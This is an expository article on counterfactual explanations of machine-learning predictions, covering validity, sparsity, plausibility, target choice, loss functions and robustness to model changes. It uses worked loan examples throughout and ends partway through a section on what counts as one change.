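# Counterfactual explanations of model predictions: the formal definition and what sets it apart

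## What a counterfactual explanation says

A counterfactual explanation accounts for one output of a predictive model by describing a different input that would have led to a different output. The usual example is a bank that refuses a loan based on a model's output, then tells the applicant that the output would have been an approval if her savings had been higher by a specific amount. She learns one fact about how the output depends on her data, but nothing about the formula or network inside the model. The bank can confirm that fact by running the altered application through the model.

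*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives an example with figures. A lender refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 a year and adds that it would have made the loan if the applicant had earned £45,000. The paper applies the same form to a network that scores the diabetes risk of women of Pima heritage, stating that a patient would have had a risk score of 0.51 if her two-hour serum insulin level had been 154.3.

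### The terms and the definition

A model, written M, is a trained function. Its input is an instance, a list of values for a fixed set of features. Its output is a prediction, which in this literature can be a decision such as "refuse" as well as a forecast. *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020) describes a mortgage applicant, Alice, whose features are income, credit score, education and age. Many classifiers compute a number, the score, and compare it with a threshold to make a prediction. The instances whose score is exactly at the threshold make up the decision boundary, and Alice's instance is on the "refuse" side of it.

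A search for counterfactuals can treat M as a black box, querying it on any input without using its inner workings. The model can therefore be arbitrarily complicated, as Verma and colleagues point out, and its owner need not disclose it. This matters even for small models. Wachter and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons to predict law students' first-year grades from three features, and it had 941 weights, a list of which would be useless to a student. The counterfactual for one student is a single sentence: with an admission-test score of 34.0 instead of 39.0, the network would have predicted an average grade.

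The instance whose prediction needs explaining is the original instance, x. The altered input is the counterfactual, x'. The target prediction, y_T, is the output that x' has to receive. One widely used definition then runs as follows in words: a counterfactual explanation is an input to which the model gives the target prediction, which differs from the original in as few features as possible, and which looks like a real case. Van Looveren, Klaise and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, set themselves this goal when they asked for "sparse, in-distribution" instances that move the prediction to a target. The property of receiving the target prediction goes by the name of validity, few changed features by that of sparsity, and resemblance to real data by that of being in-distribution, or plausible. In one line:

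minimise ‖x' − x‖₀ subject to M(x') = y_T and p(x') ≥ τ

‖x' − x‖₀ is the L0 distance, the number of features on which x' and x differ. p is the density of the data, which is high where real instances are common and low where they are rare or absent. The threshold τ sets the minimum density, and whoever builds the explanation has to choose it.

Validity and plausibility are pass-or-fail conditions here, while sparsity means changing as few features as those conditions allow. An input that changes only one feature but still leads to a refusal does not count as a counterfactual explanation.

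*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) defines the problem more generally, as minimising some measure of distance from the original instance, provided that the prediction changes and, optionally, that the new instance belongs to a set of plausible ones, such as a region of relatively high density. The one-line definition is the special case in which distance is the number of changed features, the prediction must change to a named target, and the plausible set contains every instance with density at least τ. Verma and colleagues start with only distance and validity, then add separate penalties that encourage sparsity and closeness to the training data.

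The meaning of "sparsity" varies somewhat. Van Looveren and colleagues introduce it as relative closeness to the original instance, but changing few features is different from making a small total change, for which "closeness" is the better word. If Alice needs $10,000 more in income to get a loan, a rise of $50,000 would also get her the loan. Both changes alter one feature, so both have an L0 distance of 1.

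### A loan with two features

A very small case is enough to show how these conditions interact. An applicant has two features, income x1 and savings x2. Both stand for increases over her present values, in the same unit of money, so the original instance is x = (0, 0), and the input (1, 1) describes the same person with one unit more of each. The model computes the score

f = 3x1 + 4x2 − 5

and approves when f is at least 0. At (0, 0) the score is −5, and the model refuses. The target prediction y_T is "approve". The decision boundary is the straight line 3x1 + 4x2 = 5. A unit of savings adds 4 to the score and a unit of income adds 3, so savings count for somewhat more.

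The density condition depends on how real applicants are distributed. Their income and savings rise together, and every applicant satisfies |x1 − x2| ≤ 0.5 on the same two scales. Somebody who earns one unit more than this applicant therefore has between 0.5 and 1.5 units more in savings. On a graph, the applicants fill a diagonal band through the origin. Inside the band p(x') is at least τ, and outside it p(x') is below τ.

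A real bank would have to estimate such a region from its records, and its model would rarely be a formula this short. Because this example gives both, a reader can compute f(x') by hand for any proposed x', check whether x' lies in the band, and count the features that changed.

### Where the idea came from, and what it is for

Wachter and colleagues took the form of the statement from philosophy, where David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker had analysed such conditionals in terms of the closest possible world (Freiesleben, 2020, *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*). Wachter and colleagues recast it as an objective function that ordinary optimisers can minimise. The most similar work they found in machine learning was a method by David Martens and Foster Provost that removed words from a web page so that a classifier would stop labelling it "adult".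 The method could only delete words, so it was hard to apply to a quantity such as income.

Much of the research on explanation at that time aimed to help programmers debug models. Wachter and colleagues instead asked why a person affected by a decision might want an explanation. They gave three purposes: to understand the decision, to contest it, and to act so as to get a better one next time.

A counterfactual helps people understand a decision by showing some of the facts it depended on, but not all of them. A fact that the counterfactual leaves unchanged may therefore still have affected the decision. In the law-school experiment, the counterfactuals for two black students changed their race as well as their test scores, which is evidence that the network's predictions for them depended on race. The counterfactuals for three white students left race unchanged, but this is not evidence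 that race played no part in their predictions.

A counterfactual explanation helps a person contest a decision mostly by reducing the amount of data she has to check. A company may hold tens of thousands of items about her, and if she suspects an error but does not know which items mattered, she has to check them all. If the bank tells her that a higher income would have secured the loan, she knows to check the income figure first, and if it is wrong, she has grounds for a challenge.

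The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people subject to certain fully automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved", though Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that it created no legally binding right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union found such a right in the regulation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22). It also held that a national court in a credit-scoring case could consider it sufficient to state how far different data would have changed the result. The ruling therefore permits counterfactual explanations but does not require them.

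The most ambitious purpose of a counterfactual explanation is to help people act. A counterfactual about income can tell a refused applicant whether it makes sense to reapply after a pay rise only if the bank still uses the same model when she returns. Verma and colleagues state this assumption openly. Wachter and colleagues suggest that a lender could commit by contract to approving anyone who meets the terms of a counterfactual within a set period.

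A single counterfactual may not serve every purpose. If it concerns a correct figure that the applicant cannot change, such as her age, she understands the refusal a little better but has no error to correct and nothing she can act on. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving people several different counterfactuals.

### The model and the world

The equation M(x') = y_T is a claim about M, and we can check it by running the model on x'. It can be true even if people with larger savings don't repay their loans more often, because a model can depend on a feature that has no bearing on repayment. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a man who trusts a woman because she is a Capricorn. It may be true that he would trust her less if she had another star sign, but that isn't evidence for astrology.

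The claim also holds everything else fixed. "Had your savings been higher by this much" means higher savings with income, age and all the other entries in the application unchanged. This is easy to do in a data file, but in life features tend to change together. If a counterfactual requires a master's degree, Alice would be older by the time she earned it, and age is one of the features her model uses.

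Karimi and colleagues give a numerical example of the difficulty. An applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, and the model approves applicants whose salary plus five times their balance reaches $225,000. Her total is $200,000. If she changes only one feature, she needs either a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. Now suppose that people in her position save 30 per cent of their salary, so that the balance equals 0.3 times the salary plus a personal remainder, which in her case is $2,500. A rise to $85,000 then lifts her balance to $28,000, and she is approved because 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000. The statement "with a salary of $100,000 you would have been approved" was true of the model, but as advice it asked for a salary $15,000 higher than she needed.

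The opposite error is also possible, where a person follows the advice and gains nothing. In another of their examples, a farming team wants a better rice harvest and gets a counterfactual in which the paddy is at a higher altitude. Temperature falls by about 1°C for every 100 metres climbed, so moving higher would also change this second input to the model, and the predicted yield might not improve.

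Karimi and colleagues also prove that a person who sets exactly the features named in the counterfactual to their new values will in general arrive at x' if and only if those features do not affect other features. In the salary example, raising only the balance meets this condition because salary does not depend on the balance, but raising the salary does not meet it.

They propose searching over actions instead of altered inputs. This requires a structural causal model, a set of equations that describe how each feature arises from other features and from background factors. One works out the person's background factors from her present data, imposes an action such as a new salary, recomputes every feature that the action affects, and runs M on the result. The recommendation is the least demanding action that produces the favourable prediction. Lenders seldom have the knowledge this method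 requires, because the calculation assumes complete equations and no hidden common causes.

Wachter and colleagues had declined to use causal models for much the same reason: they thought such models were extremely hard to build accurately and to explain to lay people. They conceded that a counterfactual can be a poor guide to future behaviour when changes are linked, as when a higher income comes with a change of career. How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. An applicant who contests a refusal because the bank mistyped her savings wants that one entry corrected and the others left alone, and the counterfactual describes that change. If she instead takes a better-paid job, she changes several entries at once, and the objection of Karimi and colleagues seems decisive.

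The density condition, p(x') ≥ τ, keeps the counterfactual among combinations that occur in real life, but it does not fill this gap, because it does not show how this applicant could reach one of them. In the two-feature loan example, the band shows that income and savings go together among applicants. Higher pay may produce the savings, or some third factor, such as age, may raise both. The band would look the same in either case, but a pay rise would increase the applicant's savings only in the first.

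## The target prediction: when the output counts as changed

If a model can only approve or refuse, asking for a different prediction after a refusal is the same as asking for an approval. Artelt, Visser and Hammer (2022), in *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject*, therefore leave the target out of their notation for two-class models. With three or more possible outputs, the untargeted and targeted conditions differ. The untargeted condition, M(x') ≠ M(x), accepts any prediction other than the present one, while the targeted condition, M(x') = y_T, accepts only a specified prediction, y_T. Both are in current use. *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) defines a counterfactual by the untargeted condition, while Kostrzewa, Stefanowski and Zięba (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift*, require a chosen class.

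Suppose the bank in the two-feature loan example adds a third output. It still approves applicants who score 0 or more, but it now refers those who score from −2 up to 0 to a loan officer and refuses only those below −2. The applicant at (0, 0) has a score of −5. The shortest change that gives her a different output takes her to (0.36, 0.48), where her score is −2 and she is referred to an officer. The shortest change that gets her an approval takes her to (0.6, 0.8). An untargeted search would return (0.36, 0.48), which doesn't answer her question if she asked how to get the loan. Such third outputs are realistic. Artelt and colleagues describe a mail filter that hands a message to a person when its certainty is below a threshold, and they treat this "reject" as one more possible prediction.

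Here the referral lies on the way to approval, but classes can also lie in different directions. Van Looveren and colleagues trained a classifier to sort photographs of faces into four classes, by whether the person was young or old and smiling or not. From a young, smiling face, an untargeted search could return an older face or an unsmiling one, whichever is nearer. The nearest untargeted counterfactual is the nearest of all the targeted ones, so naming a target can increase the distance but never reduce it. The untargeted condition suits a developer who wants to know which boundary an input is closest to, while a targeted one suits an applicant, who usually wants a particular outcome.

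The untargeted condition is nearly useless for numerical outputs. If a model sets an interest rate of 9 per cent, an input that gets 8.9999 per cent already satisfies the condition.

### The forms a target takes

The simplest target is a class label, such as "approve". A stricter one is a minimum probability for that class, say 0.9. For regression, where the output is a number, the target can be a single value or an interval, such as any rate up to 6 per cent. *counterfactuals* (2023), which describes an R package of the same name, uses an interval between 0 and 1 for a probability target and any interval of real numbers for a regression target. *CountARFactuals* (2024) defines validity more generally, requiring the prediction to fall within a set of desired values, which can contain just one value.

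A target can also be a list of probabilities, one for each class. A one-hot target gives 1 to one class and 0 to the rest, so it carries the same information as a label. If the probability is spread over several classes, the list is called a soft target, and it specifies how confident the model should be as well as which class should be most probable.

A single applicant chooses y_T by asking her question, but a program that explains thousands of predictions needs a rule for choosing it. Van Looveren and colleagues write this rule as a map T from the present prediction to the target, so that y_T = T(M(x)). For a classifier, T can replace the predicted class with another one. They tested their method on census records, where the model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, using y_T = 1 − M(x), which swaps the two probabilities. The model assigned one person a probability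 of 0.96 of being in the lower bracket, so the target was 0.04. It assigned the counterfactual a probability of 0.06.

This rule gives weak targets when the original prediction was uncertain. A probability of 0.55 becomes a target of 0.45, which is barely on the other side of 0.5, and a probability of 0.5 does not change. The rule also does not extend to three classes. The probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) would become (0.3, 0.8, 0.9), which add up to 2. T can instead swap two of the entries, giving (0.2, 0.7, 0.1).

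### Measuring the distance from the target

A yes-or-no test is enough to check a finished counterfactual, but most searches also need to know how far a failed candidate is from success. They use a loss, a number that falls as the prediction approaches the target. Write q for the probability that the model gives to the target class at x'. With a target of 1, the usual choices are:

- squared error, (1 − q)²
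- cross-entropy, −log q
- hinge loss, max(0, q_min − q), where q_min is the lowest acceptable probability

*Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability* (2024) gives squared error as an example of the convex losses common in earlier work. Van Looveren and colleagues use cross-entropy for classification and suggest root-mean-square error for regression. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) introduced DiCE, a method that produces several different counterfactuals at once and uses a hinge loss. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) contrasts DiCE's hinge loss with the squared loss of the three other methods it examines. Rasouli and Yu (2021) use the hinge formula above in *CARE*. For regression, they set the loss to zero inside the desired interval and to the distance from the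 nearer end outside it.

In the loan example, suppose the model turns its score f into a probability of approval with the logistic function, q = 1/(1 + e^(−f)), so that a score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5. The score rises fastest when income and savings increase in the proportion 3 to 4, and a step of length 1 in that direction adds √(3² + 4²) = 5 to it. The applicant starts with a score of −5, so she needs a step of length 1 to reach the boundary, at (0.6, 0.8). A probability of 0.9 requires a score of ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.20, so she needs a step of length (5 + 2.20)/5, or about 1.44, which takes her to a point near (0.86, 1.15).

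| Probability of approval | Score f | Length of step | Squared error | Cross-entropy | Hinge, q_min = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.007 | −5 | 0 | 0.987 | 5.01 | 0.893 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.44 | 0.01 | 0.105 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1.92 | 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0 |

Squared error and cross-entropy continue to fall past the boundary, so a more confident approval still lowers the loss. How far past the boundary the search goes depends on the weight it gives to staying near x. The hinge loss is zero from 0.9 upwards, so moving farther gains nothing and the search settles at that threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, the search settles at the boundary itself. MOC, an evolutionary search, is an example. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) describes it as measuring the gap between q and the range from 0.5 to 1.

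With a soft target of 0.9 instead of 1, squared error and cross-entropy are both lowest at a predicted probability of 0.9 and rise again above it. Squared error is then the same for a probability of 0.99 as for 0.81. This is appropriate if the counterfactual is meant to show what a 0.9 case looks like, but an applicant has no reason to object to a more secure approval.

The losses also differ at the start of the search. At a score of −5 the logistic curve is almost flat, and raising the score slightly reduces cross-entropy about 75 times as much as it reduces squared error. A search that follows the slope of the squared error may therefore make little progress when it starts from a confident refusal.

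### What the search needs from the model

Predicted labels are enough to check whether a counterfactual has reached a target class. Growing Spheres, as Kostrzewa and colleagues describe it, samples points in larger and larger spherical regions around the original until it finds a valid one. Checking whether a counterfactual has reached a probability of 0.9 requires predicted probabilities, so the R package extends one of its methods, WhatIf, from labels to probabilities so that users can set an interval as the target.

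A search can also use scores or probabilities to estimate which direction to move in. Kostrzewa and colleagues sample small random changes around a candidate, query the model for the target-class probability at each, and fit a linear formula to the results, weighting nearby samples more heavily. The formula's coefficients give the direction in which the probability rises. They needed an estimate because one of their classifiers was a decision tree, which has no usable gradient. For a differentiable model such as a neural network, a search with access to the internals can compute the gradient without these queries. In the loan example, the gradient of f is (3, 4) everywhere, which is the direction of the step above.

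### Counting valid counterfactuals

Researchers usually measure a method's validity as the share of its counterfactuals to which the model gives the target prediction, regardless of the true label. A high share may partly reflect how the method is designed. *FCA-Guided Counterfactual Explanations for Multi-Modal Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (Isa, Boukari and Aliyu, 2026) reports a validity of 1.0000 on 60 cases, but if three attempts fail, its algorithm copies features one after another from the nearest case in the target class. The authors state that this fallback guarantees the result, so the figure is no evidence of how well the main search works.

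A reported validity rate also depends on which cases are in the denominator. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, separate coverage, the share of requests for which a method returns any candidate, from base validity, the share of those candidates that the current model puts in the target class. On a wine-quality data set, the method ROAR-LIME always returned a candidate, but only 72.8 per cent of its candidates were valid. Of the valid ones, 93.1 per cent on average remained valid when the model changed. On average, then, 67.8 per cent of all requests produced a candidate that was valid both before and after the change.

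### When the model changes

A minimal counterfactual lies on or just beyond the boundary, so almost any shift of the boundary in the wrong direction invalidates it. The counterfactual (0.6, 0.8), for example, has a score of exactly 0. If the bank retrains the model and the constant in the formula moves from 5 to 5.1, the score at that point becomes −0.1 and the bank refuses the applicant even though she made the recommended changes. At (0.86, 1.15), she would still be approved with any constant up to about 7.2.

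Retraining on new data is one source of such shifts. Another is model multiplicity, which means that many different models can fit the same data equally well. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025) gives the example of an applicant who needs £5,000 more income under one model and £15,000 more under another that is just as accurate. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) cites several studies in which counterfactuals from one such model often failed on the others.

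Kostrzewa and Zięba measured how often counterfactuals remain valid when the model changes. They trained five neural networks on each of four data sets and generated counterfactuals for each network with several methods. They tested these counterfactuals on 200 altered versions of each network, 25 for each of eight kinds of change. The changes included a new random starting point for training, resampled or relabelled data, a different architecture and small random changes to the weights. Counterfactuals from the search method of Wachter and colleagues, which does not account for model change, remained valid in 67.8 per cent of tests on breast-cancer data, 60.2 per cent on wine, 58.6 per cent on diabetes and 52.1 per cent on HELOC, a data set on home-equity credit.

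The altered networks gave different predictions from the originals on only about 1 to 5 per cent of ordinary test cases, depending on the kind of change. Counterfactuals failed far more often, presumably because the search had put them close to the boundary, where small shifts matter most. If a boundary were equally likely to move either way, a point exactly on it would fail half the time, and the HELOC figure is close to that. On the breast-cancer data, the same method's counterfactuals remained valid under 96 per cent of the small weight changes but only 50 per cent of the retrainings that changed just the random starting point. An applicant can therefore lose her approval when the bank retrains its model, even with the same data and training procedure.

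Requiring a margin can put the counterfactual farther from the original case. RobX, one of the methods in the comparison, tests how stable the prediction is under small random changes to the candidate, and moves an unstable candidate towards a real training case that passes the test. On HELOC, its counterfactuals survived essentially every change, but their average distance was 0.959, against 0.435 for the method of Wachter and colleagues. (The distance is the average change per feature, relative to how much that feature typically varies.) A stricter setting raised the distance to 1.367 with no measurable gain in survival.

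The comparison with Wachter and colleagues' method, however, overstates how much extra distance robustness requires. APΔS, a method that requires the counterfactual to survive random changes to the network's weights, reached 94.7 per cent robustness on HELOC at a distance of only 0.363. Its counterfactuals were closer and more robust than the older method's on three of the four data sets. On HELOC, then, most of the robustness seems to require little extra distance, and the last few percentage points require much more. This did not hold for the breast-cancer data, where APΔS counterfactuals survived only 11 per cent of the retrainings from a new starting point. Returning the nearest training case that the model puts in the target class moved people about as far as the robust methods did but was 12 to 18 points less robust on three data sets, so distance from x does not by itself make a counterfactual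 robust.

Some recent methods build the margin into the target. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) sets a minimum for the average target-class probability across a group of models. Duell and Fan (2026), in *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes*, ask for high confidence and low variance in the prediction.

A counterfactual with a good margin can still become invalid if the model keeps changing. Kostrzewa and colleagues generated counterfactuals with RobX after 1,000 observations, then updated the classifier on 2,000 more as the underlying pattern gradually shifted. On a stream with a slowly rotating boundary, only 29 per cent of the counterfactuals for a logistic-regression model were still valid at the end. On the mildest stream, 99 to 100 per cent were. They propose repairing a counterfactual in small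 steps whenever it becomes invalid or its target-class probability falls below 0.6. This kept final validity between 95 and 100 per cent, and on the rotating stream it raised the average distance for logistic regression from 0.50 to 0.57. The data were synthetic and had few features, so counterfactuals for a real lending model could become invalid at a quite different rate. Repairing a counterfactual also changes what the applicant has to do, and they may already have acted on the old one.

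The lender could instead take some responsibility for keeping the counterfactual valid. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) considers a model owner who trains k models and deploys one under which the counterfactual is still valid. If the counterfactual is valid under a randomly chosen model with probability r, the chance that it is valid under at least one of the k models is 1 − (1 − r)^k. With r = 0.52, as in the HELOC result, and three models, that is about 89 per cent. The calculation assumes that the models are independent draws and considers one applicant at a time. A bank that has given counterfactuals to thousands of people needs a single model under which all of them are valid, which is much harder to find.

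## Sparsity: counting and limiting the changes

A counterfactual can be valid and still change every entry in a loan application. The applicant then cannot tell which changes mattered, and she may be unable to make them all. *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations* (2022) divides the features into a set C, which the counterfactual changes, and a set K, which it keeps. It argues for a small C because a person may not realistically be able to keep track of and act on every feature. Van Looveren and colleagues argue that the nearer x' is to x, the more precisely one can attribute the new prediction to particular differences.

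### Measuring a change

Write x_i for the original value of feature i and x'_i for its value in the counterfactual. Four distances are in common use:

- L0: the number of features for which x'_i ≠ x_i
- L1: Σ |x'_i − x_i|, the sum of the absolute changes
- L2: √(Σ (x'_i − x_i)²), the straight-line distance
- scaled L1: Σ |x'_i − x_i| / MAD_i, where MAD_i is the median absolute deviation of feature i

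Unlike the L0 distance, the L1 and L2 distances depend on the units of the features. If a data file records income in dollars and age in years, an income change of $1,000 outweighs an age change of 40 years. Wachter and colleagues therefore divided each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, which is the median distance between the records' values and the feature's median. A change of 1 on this scale equals a typical record's distance from the median, and a few very rich applicants hardly affect the scale. The division fails if more than half of the records share one value, as when most people report no capital gains, because the deviation is then zero.

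*Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) instead divides the change in each feature by that feature's range. The paper uses generated loan applications with incomes between $10,000 and $500,000 and credit scores between 300 and 850. If those limits set the ranges, an extra $10,000 of income counts the same as about 11 points of credit score. It would count for more if the highest income were $200,000.

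Categorical features fit easily into the L0 distance, where a new type of employer counts as one change, just as a new income does. The other distances need a numerical size for a change of category. A simple rule adds 1 if the category differs and 0 otherwise. If numerical features are scaled by their range, any change of category then counts as much as a move from the lowest recorded income to the highest, so a search for the smallest total distance will tend to leave categories unchanged.

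One-hot encoding replaces a category with a list of zeros and a single 1. Changing the category changes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so the L1 distance is 2, and a program that counts changed entries counts two changes where a person would see one. Van Looveren and colleagues applied the L1 distance to census data in which this encoding and a normalisation step had turned 12 features into 85 entries.

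One-hot encoding also puts every pair of categories equally far apart, so finishing college is as large a change as earning a doctorate. Seldon's *Counterfactual explanations with one-hot encoded categorical variables*, a page of software documentation, describes software that avoids this by learning numerical distances between a feature's categories from the other features in the data, the model's predictions, or both.

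### Three kinds of minimal change

Authors use "sparse" and "minimal" for properties that can come apart:

- fewest changes: no valid counterfactual changes a smaller number of features
- no removable change (subset-minimal): undoing some of the changes always loses the target prediction
- smallest total change: no valid counterfactual has a smaller L1, L2 or scaled distance

The loan example shows how they differ. The model approves when 3x1 + 4x2 reaches 5, where x1 is extra income and x2 is extra savings. Each input below has a score of exactly 0, so each is only just approved. The last column uses an assumed median absolute deviation of 1.5 for income and 1 for savings.

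| Change (income, savings) | L0 | L1 | L2 | Scaled L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 2 | 1.40 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| (0, 1.25) | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| (1.67, 0) | 1 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.11 |
| (0.33, 1) | 2 | 1.33 | 1.05 | 1.22 |

The L2 distance is smallest for (0.6, 0.8), which alters both features. The L1 distance is smallest for (0, 1.25), which alters only savings. The scaled distance is smallest for (1.67, 0), which alters only income. The two single-feature changes have the same L0 distance.

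Whether (0.6, 0.8) contains a removable change depends on the exact definition. The applicant's score is −1.8 if she keeps the 0.8 of savings and drops the extra income, and −3.2 if she keeps the 0.6 of income and drops the extra savings. Undoing either change loses the approval, so neither is removable when the other value is held fixed. A stricter definition lets the remaining features take new values, and it excludes (0.6, 0.8) because savings alone would be enough if they rose to 1.25.

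The two definitions agree when every feature is yes or no, because a changed feature can then take only one other value. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022) define minimal counterfactuals for this case in *A query-optimal algorithm for finding counterfactuals*, and note that a minimal counterfactual need not be optimal, meaning that it need not have the fewest changes. Suppose a bank approves anyone who has a guarantor, and anyone who has both a permanent job and a local address. An applicant with none of these could change her job and her address. Neither change is enough alone, so the pair is subset-minimal, but it is not optimal, because finding a guarantor would take only one change.

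Subset-minimal counterfactuals are much easier to find. In a model like this bank's, where gaining a feature never turns an approval into a rejection, a program can start from any valid counterfactual, return the changed features to their original values one at a time, and keep each reversal that preserves the approval. The result depends on the order. If the program starts from an applicant with all three advantages and removes the guarantor first, it ends with the job and the address.

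Readers can't always tell from the word "sparsity" which property researchers measured. Van Looveren and colleagues, who define it partly as closeness, call one altered heartbeat recording sparser than another because its alteration has an L1 size of 0.23, compared with 0.48 for the other. These figures don't measure how many points changed in either recording.

*Generating Counterfactual Explanations Under Temporal Constraints* (Buliga, Di Francescomarino and colleagues, 2025) lists closeness and sparsity as separate aims for sequences of business activities, but the two measures rank the candidates for a given case in the same order. Sparsity is the number of positions where the activity differs from the original, and closeness is that number divided by the length of the original sequence.

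*FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026) includes the number of changed features and an L1 or L2 distance as separate terms in one objective. *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* also reports the number and size of changes separately, using flight records. The median number of changed features was between 3 and 5 in its four test scenarios, but this count alone would not show that departure delay changed often and by a large amount.

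### Why the L1 distance tends to produce few changes

On a graph of the loan example, all points at the same L2 distance from the applicant form a circle, and all points at the same L1 distance form a square with its corners on the axes. Suppose each shape grows from (0, 0) until it touches the line 3x1 + 4x2 = 5. The circle touches the line at (0.6, 0.8), where the radius is perpendicular to the line. The square touches it with a corner, at (0, 1.25), and at a corner only one feature has changed.

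Arithmetic gives the same result. One unit of L1 distance adds 4 to the score if it all goes into savings, 3 if it all goes into income, and something in between if the applicant splits it. She needs 5 points, so the smallest change that works is 5/4 = 1.25 units of savings. With a linear score and any number of features, the whole change goes into the feature with the largest coefficient. If two features tie for the largest coefficient, any split of the change between them has the same L1 distance, so the solution need not be sparse.

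Squaring removes this effect. At (0, 1.25), a first 0.1 of income adds only 0.01 to the sum of squares but reduces the required change in savings by 0.075. The L2 solution therefore spreads the change over every feature that influences the score. Searches that do not favour single features can change many features at once. On the Adult census data, *Improving Decision Sparsity* (2024) found that Growing Spheres changed 14 features, while DiCE changed about 2.

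Scaling changes which corner the boundary meets first. If income has a median absolute deviation of 1.5, one scaled unit of income equals 1.5 ordinary units and adds 4.5 to the score, while one scaled unit of savings adds 4. The bank's advice therefore changes from saving more to earning more, although the model is the same.

Minimizing L1 distance tends to change only one feature, but it may change more when there are further constraints. Suppose the applicant cannot raise her savings by more than 1. The smallest L1 distance is now 1.33, at (0.33, 1), where she raises her savings by the full 1 and earns more to make up the rest. This changes both features, even though (1.67, 0) would still work and changes only one.

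It can also fail if the model is not linear. Suppose a model with diminishing returns approves an applicant when √x1 + √x2 reaches 1, where x1 is income and x2 is savings, and both start at 0. Changing only one feature requires a rise of 1. Raising both by 0.25 is enough, because √0.25 + √0.25 = 1, and the L1 distance is only 0.5. The first small increase in each feature has the most effect, so the smallest total change raises both.

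Researchers often minimise L1 anyway because L0 is awkward for gradient-based search. L0 counts the changed features, so it changes only when a feature reaches or leaves its original value and gives the search no direction in which to move. L1 falls steadily as a feature returns towards its original value.

### The cost of finding the fewest changes

The obvious exact method for finding the sparsest counterfactual is to try every change of one feature, then every change of two, and so on until the prediction flips. With 100 yes-or-no features, there are 100 single changes, 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and 3,921,225 sets of four. If the sparsest counterfactual changes four features, the method may need more than four million queries.

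Blanc and colleagues prove that a much smaller number is enough for some models. They assume that the model has two possible outputs, that the algorithm can query it on any input, and that it is monotone, meaning that raising a feature's value never lowers the prediction. The loan model is monotone, but a model that marks applicants down for both very short and very long repayment periods is not.

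Their bound uses three quantities. The number of features is d. Δ is the number of changes in the sparsest counterfactual. The sensitivity S is the largest number of features, at any one input, that could each flip the prediction on their own. In the loan model S is 2, since the refused applicant can get an approval through income alone or savings alone. The algorithm needs at most

S^O(Δ) · log d

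queries, compared with d^O(Δ) for trying every combination. The notation O(Δ) stands for some constant multiple of Δ. The bound therefore describes how the cost grows and does not give a number of queries for a particular bank. The saving is large when S is much smaller than d.

The algorithm treats the model as a decision tree, which tests one feature after another along a path from its root, and builds only the parts of the tree it needs. If changing a single feature flips the prediction for x, the tree must test that feature on x's path, because changing any other feature leaves x on the same path. The algorithm therefore tries only the features on that path. For two changes, it also follows the paths that x takes after each single change. To choose which features the tree should test, it looks for a small set of features whose values can determine the prediction regardless of the others.

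For yes-or-no features, the algorithm returns, with high probability, every counterfactual with the fewest changes. When features can take many values, it returns every smallest set of features that could flip the prediction, since listing all possible values would be infeasible. Blanc and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do essentially better in the worst case. They don't require counterfactuals to be plausible, so the algorithm can return a combination of features that no real applicant has.

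Another theorem concerns local search, in which each new query differs from an earlier one in exactly one feature. Suppose a model's output copies one unknown feature out of 1,000, and the search starts from an input where all features are zero. A local search can test only one new feature with each query, so it needs at least 900 queries to find that feature with a probability of 0.9. An algorithm that can switch on 500 features at once can halve the number of candidate features with each query and finish in about 10.

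A greedy search that queries one-feature steps and keeps the most promising one is a local search, so this limit applies to it, though a thousand queries take little compute for most models. The theorem is about the number of queries, so it does not show that greedy search returns too many changes. Trying every combination in order of size is also a local search, and it always finds the minimum.

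Whether it does depends on how the features combine. Lemaire, Guyomard and colleagues (2023), in *Viewing the process of generating counterfactuals as a source of knowledge*, use a naive Bayes classifier to predict which telephone customers will leave. Its score, the logarithm of the ratio between the two class probabilities, is a sum with one term per variable. The model has 10 variables, divided into 36 intervals or groups of values, so each customer has 26 possible single changes. The program stores the effect of each change, makes the change with the largest effect, then repeats this with the remaining variables until the prediction flips. Because the effects add up, no other set of the same size could move the score further, so this greedy search finds a counterfactual with the fewest changes.

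This reasoning fails when the score is not additive. Suppose an applicant gains 1 point for a guarantor and 5 points for having both a permanent job and a local address, but nothing for either of those alone, and approval requires 5 points. A greedy search adds the guarantor first, because it is the only change that raises the score by itself, and ends up with three changes, although the job and the address would have been enough.

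### What counts as one change

Unlike a loan application, a photograph does not come divided into features. Van Looveren and colleagues scaled their photographs of faces to 128 by 128 pixels, each with three colour values, so every photograph consists of 49,152 numbers. Darkening a person's hair changes thousands of these numbers, though most people would call it one change.
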